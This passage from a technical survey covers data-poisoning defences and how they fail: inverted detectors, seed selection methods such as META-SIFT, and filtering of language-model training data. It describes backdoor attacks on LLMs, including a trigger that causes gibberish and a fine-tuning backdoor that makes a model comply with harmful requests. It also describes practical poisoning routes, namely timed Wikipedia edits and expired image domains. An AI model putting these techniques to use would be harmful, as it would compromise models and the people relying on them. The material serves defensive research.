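Polygraph sets its threshold so that it blocks no more than a chosen share of innocuous samples. If the owner sets that share below 5%, the filter must let every worm through. Newsome and colleagues expect most sites to accept this, because few can tolerate blocking many legitimate users. The attack makes one kind of legitimate request rank as more suspicious than the worms. But because of how Polygraph chooses its threshold, the filter either misses the worms or blocks too many legitimate requests, rather than blocking those requests while letting the worms through.

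Poisoning another version of Polygraph only makes it miss worms. Its signature requires every feature that all the worm samples share. An attacker can add unnecessary features to the early samples and later drop them one at a time, so the signature always requires something that the latest worm lacks. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, an ordinary worm that varied its code infected 4,990 before the system had a correct signature. With this trick, it infected about 330,000. The version that uses scores resists the trick because it sets its threshold using innocuous traffic that lacks the extra features.

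*Paragraph* matters for detectors like SAGE because it shows that correct marks are not enough. The attacker made the confirmed poison and can choose what it looks like. If the two correctly marked poisoned images in a seed resembled one group of legitimate images but not the rest of the poison, SAGE could remove that group and miss the other poisoned images. Clean references from the same group would offer some protection, because SAGE would then remove a member of the group only if it resembled the poisoned images more closely than the clean references.

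### Why inversion is hard to notice

A completely inverted filter should be easy to spot because it would discard so much data. With exchanged marks, SAGE would discard 98% of CIFAR-10, but many filters can't discard that much. If SAGE had a fixed quota of 5%, it would remove 2,500 images whether its marks were right or wrong. With exchanged marks, these would be the images least like the confirmed poison, so nearly all of them would be legitimate.

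Inversion may also affect only one class. Suppose a dataset has 200 classes of 500 images, and a filter normally discards 1% of each. In one class, the attacker has poisoned 50 images and controls the seed, so the filter discards the 450 legitimate images and keeps the 50 poisoned ones. It removes 1,445 of the 100,000 images overall, or 1.4% instead of 1%. That total looks normal even though only poisoned images remain in the class, but a count for each class would show that this one lost 450 of its 500 images.

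Testing the detector on its own seed can give false reassurance. Suppose a defender leaves out one seed image at a time and checks whether SAGE predicts its mark from the others. If all the marks are swapped, each prediction reverses, but so does the mark it is checked against, so the measured accuracy is the same as with correct marks, apart from ties. A larger seed would not help, because the swapped marks are still consistent with one another.

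When a seed is only partly poisoned, whether the flag rate reveals the poisoning depends on the detector. In the one-dimensional example, the detector that estimates both mean and spread never flags more than about 4% of points drawn in the same proportions as its seed, whatever $k$ is, so its flag rate always looks normal. The detector with a fixed width flags 28% of such points at $k=5$ and 50% at $k=10$, which ought to worry the defender. But at $k=20$ it flags only 0.3%, the same as with a clean seed.

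If a defender inspects some of the discarded points and finds only legitimate data, that is weak evidence that the detector is reversed, because even a working filter discards mostly legitimate data when poison is rare. In the first example, with a contamination rate of 1%, about 15% of the working detector's flags were correct, so a defender who inspects 10 of its discarded points at random has a 19% chance of finding no poison. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, they could inspect 50 and still have about a 41% chance of finding none. These figures also assume that the defender can recognise poison, which is the same ability they needed to build a clean seed.

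Testing the trained model on the seed has a similar flaw. If the seed and the training data left after filtering both come mainly from the attacker, a model trained on that data will do well on the seed. An independent test set would show that the filter had removed a large legitimate group, but it would not expose a backdoor unless it included the trigger. Even knowing whether an attack succeeded can mislead. EPIC was inverted against gradient matching, which uses no trigger, yet the attack mostly failed after filtering, so detecting the inversion required knowing which images were poisoned.

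## Obtaining and checking a clean seed

The simplest way to get a seed is to draw points at random from the untrusted data. If the contamination rate is $c$, a random seed of $m$ points contains no poison with probability

$$(1-c)^m.$$

| Seed size | Wholly clean at 1% contamination | Wholly clean at 0.1% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

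A larger seed covers more of the legitimate data but is less likely to be clean. To be 95% sure of a clean seed, a defender can draw at most 5 points at a contamination rate of 1%, or 51 at 0.1%. Both seeds are far too small to cover rare groups. In the earlier example, with 30 rare points among 9,900 legitimate ones, the defender needed a seed of about 1,000 points to be 95% sure of including at least one rare point.

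A large random seed will almost certainly contain some poison, but a detector that uses a median or a majority vote can tolerate a seed that is about 1% poison.

Balancing the seed across classes can also make it more likely to contain poison. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned and all the poison is in one class that makes up 2% of the data, so half of that class is poisoned. A seed of two random points from each of ten classes is then clean only 25% of the time, compared with 82% for 20 points drawn at random from the whole dataset.

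The defender can avoid this problem by getting the seed from outside the untrusted dataset. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, suggest that defenders take and label their own photos or use a trustworthy outside source. Their detector needs between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, which one organisation could plausibly collect. The new photos must resemble the legitimate training data. When nobody can collect such data, the defender has to find clean points inside the untrusted dataset.

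### Inspection by people

In the META-SIFT paper, Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can tell clean images from poisoned ones by inspecting them. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labeling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each set, a different attack had poisoned 10% of the images. Three annotators inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one. They saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

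The table shows how much poison they missed. The last three columns are calculations, not experimental results. They give the chance that a seed is entirely clean if 1% of the original images are poisoned and the defender keeps only images that pass inspection.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison missed | Clean seed of 22 | Clean seed of 100 | Clean seed of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
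| Label only | 1 | 8% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Features and label | 10 | 11% | 97% | 89% | 30% |
| Features only | 5 | over 86% | 81% | 39% | 0.007% |

Inspection helps a lot when the attacker has changed the label, but it is almost useless when only the features have changed. The annotators wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Flagging that share of all images at random would miss about 91% of the poison, so their miss rate of 86% is only slightly better than chance.

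More inspectors would catch more wrong labels. If three people had to approve each image and their errors were unrelated, a seed of 1,000 would be free of flipped labels about 99% of the time. Poison that changes only the features would still make up 0.85% of the approved images, down from 1% before inspection. In practice, people probably overlook the same difficult images, so the 99% figure is optimistic.

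Wrongly rejecting a clean image does little harm, because the defender needs only a small seed. But inspectors are probably most likely to reject odd-looking images, which would leave unusual legitimate groups out of the seed.

The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger images. The label-only result also comes from just three annotators.

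### Automatic selection

An anomaly score can also select a seed if the defender keeps the points that look *least* suspicious. Zeng and colleagues tried five such scores on CIFAR-10 and picked 100 images from each class. The table shows how many of the 100 images from the attacked class were clean:

| Selection method | Flipped labels (cat to dog) | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
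| Random choice | 83 | 90 | 90 | 67 |
| Nearest to the class average, in pixels | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Nearest to a reconstructed class centre | 93 | 0 | 73 | 62 |
| Lowest spectral score | 83 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Highest early training loss | 69 | 82 | 92 | 67 |
| Influence on the training loss | 72 | 88 | 92 | 70 |

Before rounding, half of the 20 results are worse than random choice. Even the best result leaves six poisoned images among the 100, and a single poisoned image in a seed of that size disabled the frequency detector.

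The zero in the table refers to the wholly poisoned set of dog photos from the earlier discussion of Narcissus. If the reconstructed dog contains the trigger, photos with the trigger rank first. Narcissus altered 500 of the 5,000 dog photos, so if all 500 rank first, even a seed five times larger would contain no clean dog photos.

Only 10% of the whole seed is poisoned in this case, because the other nine classes are clean. But a detector that models normal data separately for each class has no legitimate dog images to learn from. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on traffic signs, every image the same method picked from the attacked class was again poisoned.

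The loss method can fail almost as badly, because it favours images with high early loss and so picks ones with wrong labels. When Zeng and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels, about 90% of the images it chose were mislabelled.

### META-SIFT

Zeng and colleagues propose META-SIFT as a better selection method. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned examples badly, because the attacker has changed their features, their labels or both. It therefore searches for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other.

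Let $v_i$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that says how strongly example $z_i$ belongs to the training part. The ideal split solves

$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,\ell(\theta_v;z_i), \qquad \theta_v=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i),$$

where $\theta_v$ is the model trained with those weights. Trying every split is impossible, so META-SIFT approximates the solution:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
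2. Go through the data again in batches. For each batch, make a trial update of the model, then adjust a small network that assigns each example a weight based on its loss. The aim is to increase the trial model's loss on examples with low weights. Then update the model itself with the new weights.
3. Repeat the first two steps from different random starting points to get several scorers, usually five.
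4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, and give each scorer a differently altered copy of the dataset.
5. Average the weights for each image and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

In the paper, step 2 adjusts the weights by gradient *descent*, although the objective is meant to be maximized. This is presumably a slip, but the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

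The split alone doesn't show which part is clean, since a model trained on poison may also predict clean data badly. META-SIFT assumes that poison makes up less than half of every class. It starts with all the weights at 1 and stops early, so that most of the data stays in the training part.

When this assumption held, every 1,000-image seed that META-SIFT chose in the reported tests was free of poisoned images. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and most of the same attacks on traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the seeds stayed clean when 40% of the attacked class was poisoned. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the chosen images were poisoned, depending on the attack.

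With a META-SIFT seed, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of BadNets images, almost as many as with a seed known to be clean.

Some of the META-SIFT paper's figures for rival selection methods must be wrong, so comparisons with those methods need care. At a contamination rate of 40%, the paper reports that one rival picked 3.6 times as much poison as random choice would. By the paper's own definition, that would make more than 100% of the chosen images poisoned. This doesn't affect META-SIFT's own results.

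The claim of 100% precision applies only to small seeds. Zeng and colleagues say that META-SIFT can reliably choose about 5% of a dataset, which isn't enough to train an accurate model. Its ranking also works poorly for choosing which points to remove. When *SAGE* used it to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images, at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images were among those discarded.

META-SIFT may also favour typical examples. If the rest of the data doesn't help to predict a rare legitimate group, that group will have a high loss, as poison does, and get low weights. A seed can therefore be clean and still lack the examples needed to protect that group. Zeng and colleagues did not test for this.

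The META-SIFT paper tests attackers who know the method and have the whole dataset. One attacker altered the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data fitted them well, which lowered the images' average loss from 5.1 to 0.0015. Another trained copies of META-SIFT's scorers and altered the poisoned images until those copies chose only poisoned images for the attacked class. Both attacks failed because the defender trains new scorers on the altered data, and these still chose 1,000 clean images.

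These results are only partly reassuring, because the alterations often ruined the attack itself. Narcissus's success rate fell from 100% to 6% or 10%. BadNets is the better test because it still succeeded 89% or 92% of the time after the changes, and META-SIFT still avoided it. Zeng and colleagues call the design of a successful adapted attack an open question.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also argues that finding a few clean points is easier than finding all the poison. Its method divides each class into clusters at several layers of a network and keeps only the examples in the largest cluster at each of those layers. From these, it selects as the seed the examples whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. To expand the seed, it trains a model to forget the seed while learning the rest of the data, then adds the examples with the highest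 loss. Like META-SIFT, the method needs most of each class to be clean. It may also exclude legitimate minority examples, because they tend to form the smaller clusters.

### A reference from an outside model

A pretrained model can provide a reference for normal data that the attacker's data did not influence. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP can compare an image with the class names and estimate the probability of each class, without training on the dataset being checked.

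The method gives each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ two scores, one from CLIP and one from a model trained on the suspect data for five epochs:

$$S_i^{\text{CLIP}}=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad S_i^{\text{model}}=-\log p_{\text{model}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A high CLIP score suggests that the label doesn't match the image. A low score from the other model means that the model learned the example unusually quickly, which suggests a trigger. The method removes the share $\sigma$ of images with the highest CLIP scores and the share $\sigma$ with the lowest scores from the other model, and keeps the rest as the clean subset. If $\sigma$ were 0.2, between 60% and 80% of the data would remain.

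The method uses one model to look for wrong labels and the other to look for triggers, so it largely avoids the loss filter's problem of deciding whether high or low loss is suspicious.

After splitting the data, the method retrains the suspect model on the clean subset and makes it unlearn the suspicious examples. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, this reduced the average success rate of eleven backdoors from 97.2% to 0.2%. The best of eight other defences reduced it to 20.3%. Xu and colleagues also gave the clean subset to defences that normally need trusted data. They report that these defences could perform better with the subset than with a genuinely clean set equal to 5% of the training data.

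A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the subset was clean, because the retraining and unlearning also lower it. In one test, the method reduced attack success to 0.7% with a version of CLIP that was only 7.5% accurate. Such a weak model can't identify wrong labels very well, so other parts of the method probably caused much of the reduction.

The defender also has to trust CLIP. Xu and colleagues report that their method still worked when CLIP contained its own backdoor. The risk could be greater if one attacker put the same trigger in both CLIP and the dataset, a kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues consider for pretrained models in general. CLIP's score would then favour the attacker's label, and only the other score could reveal the poison. CLIP may also score legitimate images from specialised fields incorrectly, which would leave them out of the seed.

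### Grouping points by source

Records of where data came from, known as *provenance*, can help detect poisoning when individual points look normal. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues give the example of a regulator that uses sensors to learn how factory emissions affect air quality. A factory could mislead the model by releasing chemicals near its own sensors on days when the air is good. It can't change the readings at other factories, so the poison comes from only a few sources.

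Their method judges each source as a whole:

1. Group the untrusted points by source, such as the sensor that recorded them.
2. Train one model with a group and another without it.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on trusted data.
4. Remove the group if accuracy without it is higher by more than a threshold.

To set the threshold, the defender repeats the comparison with groups of legitimate points and measures how much accuracy normally changes. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 such trials and used the mean plus one standard deviation.

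Testing a whole group is similar to RONI, but it makes harm easier to detect. If the 50 poisoned emails in the earlier example all came from one account, testing that account's emails together could reveal them, even though each one's effect is too weak to detect alone. Grouping also requires training far fewer models.

In a simulation with ten devices and 300 trusted points, the method improved accuracy even when seven devices were compromised. In a related test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, it needed at least 100 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 380 to come close to perfect detection.

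Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version that needs no trusted data. It holds back part of each source's data for testing and leaves out a source's own points when judging that source. It helped when little of the data was poisoned, but once a quarter was poisoned, it worked no better than having no defence.

Two compromised sources can also protect each other in this version. In one simulation, device A supplied poison that shifted the model's boundary, and device B supplied falsely labeled points between the true boundary and the shifted one. Device A looked helpful because, when it was removed, the model's predictions no longer matched B's false labels and measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%.

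B can instead make an honest device look harmful by placing its points on the other side of the shifted boundary. The filter is inverted if it removes the honest device and keeps the compromised ones. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking earlier decisions whenever the filter finds another compromised device. In their simulations, the method could identify B, which makes this possible. But rechecking increases the number of checks for $k$ devices from about $k$ to about $k^2$.

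All of this assumes that sources are hard to fake. The paper relies on sensors that sign their readings and on records that nobody can alter. Grouping by account gives much less protection on a website where anyone can open a hundred accounts.

Provenance can also help a defender choose a seed, though Baracaldo and colleagues don't test this use. If an attacker controls 1 of 100 sensors but supplies half the data, a random seed will be about half poisoned, while a seed with one point from each sensor will contain at most one poisoned point.

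### Checking for an inverted detector

A defender can first test the seed. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, propose a test, DIVA, that needs no clean data from the same source. It measures how accurately a classifier fits a dataset, then estimates how accurate that classifier would be on clean data. A model trained on other datasets makes this estimate from 27 measures of the dataset's complexity, such as how much the classes overlap. If the classifier fits the data much better than estimated, DIVA flags the dataset as poisoned.

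Chang and colleagues evaluated DIVA only on two-class data with flipped labels. Using it to check a seed is a reasonable extension that they did not test. A seed of 22 images is probably too small for DIVA, and DIVA may miss a backdoor because backdoors leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged.

The most direct check on the detector is to run it on known clean and known poisoned points that were never part of the seed. This measures the false alarm rate and the detection rate separately. Researchers do this routinely, and it can reveal inversions that have nothing to do with a poisoned seed. Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 after poisoning a fifth of one class. They kept most of a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layers, which left poisoned and clean images hard to tell apart:

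| Detector | BadNets: poisoned images flagged | BadNets: clean images flagged | Blended: poisoned images flagged | Blended: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 37% | 64% | 37% |
| SPECTRE | 22% | 38% | 29% | 38% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 6% | 0% | 7% |

SPECTRE was inverted against both attacks, and activation clustering was inverted against Blended. Neither used a trusted seed.

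Ten points of each kind are enough to expose a complete reversal, but a mild one takes many more. In the first example of an inverted detector, the detection rate was 2% and the false alarm rate was 5.9%. A defender would need roughly 300 points of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart.

A defender rarely has examples of an unknown attacker's poison, so they usually have to make their own to test the detector. The detector may catch these and still miss the real attack. If it has learned from a poisoned seed to accept one patch, a test with a different patch may show nothing wrong. Some detectors can't recognise a trigger until the network has learned it, so the defender has to include the test poison in a trial training run and leave it out of the final one. Zhang and colleagues knew which points they had poisoned, so their results don't show how well the check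 works against an unknown attack.

A defender can also build two detectors from independently sourced seeds and compare what they flag. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 points, the working detector and the inverted one each flagged 585. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, two working detectors should have about 106 flagged points in common, while a working detector and an inverted one should have only about 31. Real detectors probably share many false alarms on unusual legitimate points, which would make the difference smaller.

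This check depends on the seeds being independent. If each seed has a 20% chance of containing poison, two independent seeds will both be contaminated 4% of the time. Two samples from the same dataset, checked by the same inspectors, may contain the same kind of poison, and both detectors will then give the same wrong answer. If the detectors give different answers, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, and the difference may only mean that the seeds cover different legitimate groups. Cretu and colleagues used a similar idea to clean data by exchanging models between sites, but none of the studies discussed here tests whether comparing two seeds reveals inversion.

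A cap on removals can limit the damage from an inverted detector. If the filter may remove at most 5% of each class, it can't discard nearly all of a class's legitimate data, but it could still remove an entire minority subgroup that makes up 3% of the class. Reaching the cap should stop the filter and trigger a review. If the filter instead removes the 5% and carries on, the cap becomes a fixed quota, which hides an inversion.

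Existing results suggest which inversions a cap would catch, although the experiments did not test caps for this purpose. SPECTRE flagged about 38% of the data in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a cap of 10% would have stopped it. *SAGE* reports that EPIC removed about 35% of the poisoned images and 40% of the clean ones on Tiny ImageNet, so the same cap would have stopped EPIC too. But it would not have stopped activation clustering, which flagged only about 7% of the data when it missed every Blended image. A cap can also stop a working filter when there is a lot of poison to remove.

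People can also review what the filter removed, but the inspection study by Zeng and colleagues suggests that this works only for some attacks. If a reviewer checks 100 removed images and makes mistakes at the same rates as the study's annotators, the results would be as follows. When the filter is inverted and all 100 images are legitimate, the reviewer will call about 91 of them clean. When the filter works and all 100 have flipped labels, the reviewer will call only about 8 clean, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. But if the attacker changed only the features, the reviewer will call about 86 of the 100 poisoned images clean, which is almost the same result as for an inverted filter. The defender may then restore the poisoned images.

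For mislabeled poison, the retraining check that Chen and colleagues tested with activation clustering is a better option. The defender trains a model without the removed examples, then checks whether its predictions for those examples match their labels. For clean-label poison, the defender may have to review sources instead of images, because a person can check who supplied a photo even when the photo looks normal.

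## Filtering the training data of language models

The filters discussed so far were mostly tested on datasets of 100,000 examples or fewer, often with about 1% poison. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text mostly from the public web. A pretraining dataset can contain billions of documents, of which only a few hundred may be poisoned.

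### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally got more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset.

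Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with *perplexity*, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

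The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The attack also worked in *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

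Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives fine-tuning. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened when training continued on clean text. So the gibberish result doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished assistant.

### How many false alarms a filter can afford

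Suppose clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens. The largest models' training data then contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 is poisoned. Even a filter that catches all 250 poisoned documents would produce mostly false alarms at ordinary rates:

| False alarm rate | Legitimate documents flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 million | 1 in 31,000 |
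| 1% | 1.5 million | 1 in 6,200 |
| 0.01% | 15,500 | 1 in 63 |
| 0.00016% | 250 | 1 in 2 |

If people have to review every flagged document, the false alarm rate needs to be in the range covered by the last two rows. With ten billion documents and the same 250 poisoned ones, the false alarm rate would have to be 1 in 40 million for half the flags to be correct.

Developers can accept far more false alarms from a filter that discards what it flags, because they already throw away most raw web text. The filter's detection rate matters more. Catching 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, and attacks with that number failed in the experiments. But an attacker who expects a detection rate of 90% can plant 2,500 documents and still have 250 left.

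If an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, raising their share of the data hardly matters. An inverted filter is then little worse than one that cannot detect poison, apart from the good data it discards.

A very strict threshold requires a large trusted sample. If the threshold is the highest score among the trusted documents, an average false alarm rate of 1 in 620,000 requires about 620,000 trusted documents. One person checking them at one minute each would need about five working years. A random sample of that size from the training data would contain one poisoned document on average.

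### Perplexity, embeddings and model judges

A perplexity filter uses another language model to score each document. If a document has $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token. The filter's picture of normal text comes from whatever that model was trained on. If its training data contained the same poison, the poison will look less surprising. The threshold can come from a second reference. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which filters documents that a model looks up when answering questions, uses a percentile of the scores in a reference set.

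Perplexity should be good at catching random tokens, but it is a poor test of whether fluent text is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. A filter that discarded everything above 42 would therefore remove half of the FineWeb text and less than half of the poison.

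*Embedding* filters turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and flag unusual points, as the earlier filters did with image features. They also work poorly when the poison has an ordinary subject and style, because a false statement can lie very close to a true one.

A language model can also judge whether each document looks poisoned. Its reference is everything it learned in training, plus any instructions about what to look for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models and their human annotators the same rules for finding errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels was only 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a similar measure.

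### Quality classifiers are seed-based detectors

Developers also use classifiers to select good text for pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers typically learn to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value. They are meant to remove junk, but a classifier trained to prefer a curated corpus works like an anomaly detector with a trusted seed.

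Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of curated and ordinary web documents. Let $p_C(x)$ and $p_W(x)$ be the probabilities of document $x$ in the two collections. An ideal classifier estimates the probability that $x$ came from the curated corpus as

$$\frac{p_C(x)}{p_C(x)+p_W(x)},$$

so it ranks documents by the ratio $r(x)=p_C(x)/p_W(x)$. The curated corpus is the trusted seed, $-\log r(x)$ is the anomaly score, and the pipeline removes documents that score too high. The ordinary web documents provide a second set of references, much as the confirmed poison does in SAGE.

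Suppose an attacker gets a phrase into a share $q$ of the curated documents, and the phrase appears in a share $c$ of the ordinary ones. If the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the document, it multiplies $r(x)$ by $q/c$. With 20 altered documents in a curated corpus of 200,000, $q$ is 0.01%. If $c$ is 0.00016%, the phrase multiplies the ratio by about 62. This could let through many poisoned documents that would otherwise have failed.

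Legitimate documents without the phrase are almost unaffected, because their ratio changes by a factor of $(1-q)/(1-c)$, or about 0.9999. As with most contaminated seeds, the result is a blind detector. Making it reject legitimate text would take a much larger change, such as replacing every curated document in some dialect, which might cause the classifier to reject other documents in that dialect. Swapping the labels "curated" and "ordinary" would reverse the ranking, as exchanging the marks does in SAGE.

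A real classifier may give little weight to a phrase that appears only 20 times in its training data, so the factor of 62 is idealised. None of the studies discussed here measures the effect of poisoning a language-model filter's reference corpus.

But a filter with a clean reference can still accept poison more readily than legitimate text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the quality classifier for DCLM, another pretraining dataset, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw web crawl. Used alone, it would have a detection rate of 57.4% and a false alarm rate of 88.8%, making it an inverted detector. Filtering with it would nearly quadruple the ratio of poison to legitimate pages. A classifier for FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational text, also scored the poison slightly above ordinary FineWeb text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest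 that this is because most of the poison resembles technical documentation.

### Wikipedia edits and expired domains

An attacker could alter a curated corpus if it came from a site that anyone can edit. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied this problem for Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made just before an article was copied could remain in the snapshot after an editor had corrected the live page.

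Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other language editions. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep real attacks well below these figures. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large pretraining dataset, according to Graf and colleagues. But if Wikipedia is also used as the example of good text for a quality classifier, poisoned articles could affect which other documents stay in the dataset.

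Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. In January 2026, Wikimedia reduced its snapshots from two a month to one and introduced a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2* (2026). Wikimedia did not give poisoning as the reason, and the old system still produces the file of articles without discussion pages. The change may mainly reduce an attacker's opportunities from two a month to one.

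The other attack that Carlini and colleagues studied targets datasets of captioned images that provide the images only as web addresses, so each user has to download them. Anyone can buy an expired domain and replace the images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

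The remedy is to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six datasets have since added hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

A hash check is a filter with a separate trusted reference for every image. It catches practically every replaced image, but it raises many false alarms. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. If none of the other 1.8 million was malicious, the false alarm rate was 62%, mostly because websites resize or recompress their images. The check also can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash.

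### Tests on web text and code

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran Poison Fountain's text through three complete filtering pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind of text the filters removed. The study reports results for raw pages in all languages, so the figures for English pages under the complete pipelines are estimates. They are based on English's 28.1% share of the raw crawl and assume that only English pages survived.

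| Filter | Poison Fountain text | Raw English pages | Real technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier alone | 57.4% | 88.8% | – |
| Complete DCLM pipeline | 99.9% | about 99% | 99.8% |
| FineWeb pipeline | 87.0% | about 69% | 99.7% |
| C4 pipeline | 49.2% | about 46% | 44.7% |

The complete DCLM pipeline has a high detection rate only because it removes almost everything. FineWeb's pipeline removes a larger share of the poison than of the English web pages, but it removes an even larger share of the genuine documentation. Most of the poison that the pipelines removed failed one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Documentation often fails this rule too, so the rule detects the format of a text rather than errors in it.

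The results for code were worse. StarCoder2's pipeline removed 6.4% of Poison Fountain's code and 5.0% of real code from GitHub, so it barely distinguished between them. Human auditors found errors in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code before filtering and 65.2% of what remained afterward. Because they found no error in about a third of the supposedly poisoned documents, the detection rates are hard to interpret exactly.

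Filters can also be sensitive to trivial changes. FineWeb's pipeline let through 16.4% of computer-generated nonsense designed to waste crawlers' time, and 91.9% after one change in punctuation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb dataset and found one page from a similar nonsense generator, which had therefore passed the filters.

Graf and colleagues tested a different route for poisoning, in which an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. They replaced existing comments in saved web pages with poisoned ones, then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages and 92.8% of comparable pages with natural comments. The high detection rate is again weak evidence that the filters recognize poison, because the false alarm rate is almost as high. The comments averaged about 38 words, so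 most of the text that the filters processed was probably legitimate.

Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of attempted injections would reach the training data, after allowing for pages that don't accept comments and comments lost when software extracts the text. An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. The estimate comes from simulations, and real websites may block many automated comments.

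### Poison in harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so a developer can examine each example more closely, but the poison can also be harder to recognise. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on poisoned pairs of instructions and responses, running each detector on the instructions, the responses and the complete pairs. Most of these nine combinations detected none of the poisoned examples, which were fluent, on topic and free of openly harmful content.

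In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model can learn something unrelated even to the subject of its training data. A teacher model is told to love cats and then generates sequences of numbers. A student model trains on those numbers and sometimes begins to express a love of cats, although the data never mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that this worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute than full fine-tuning. The original effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

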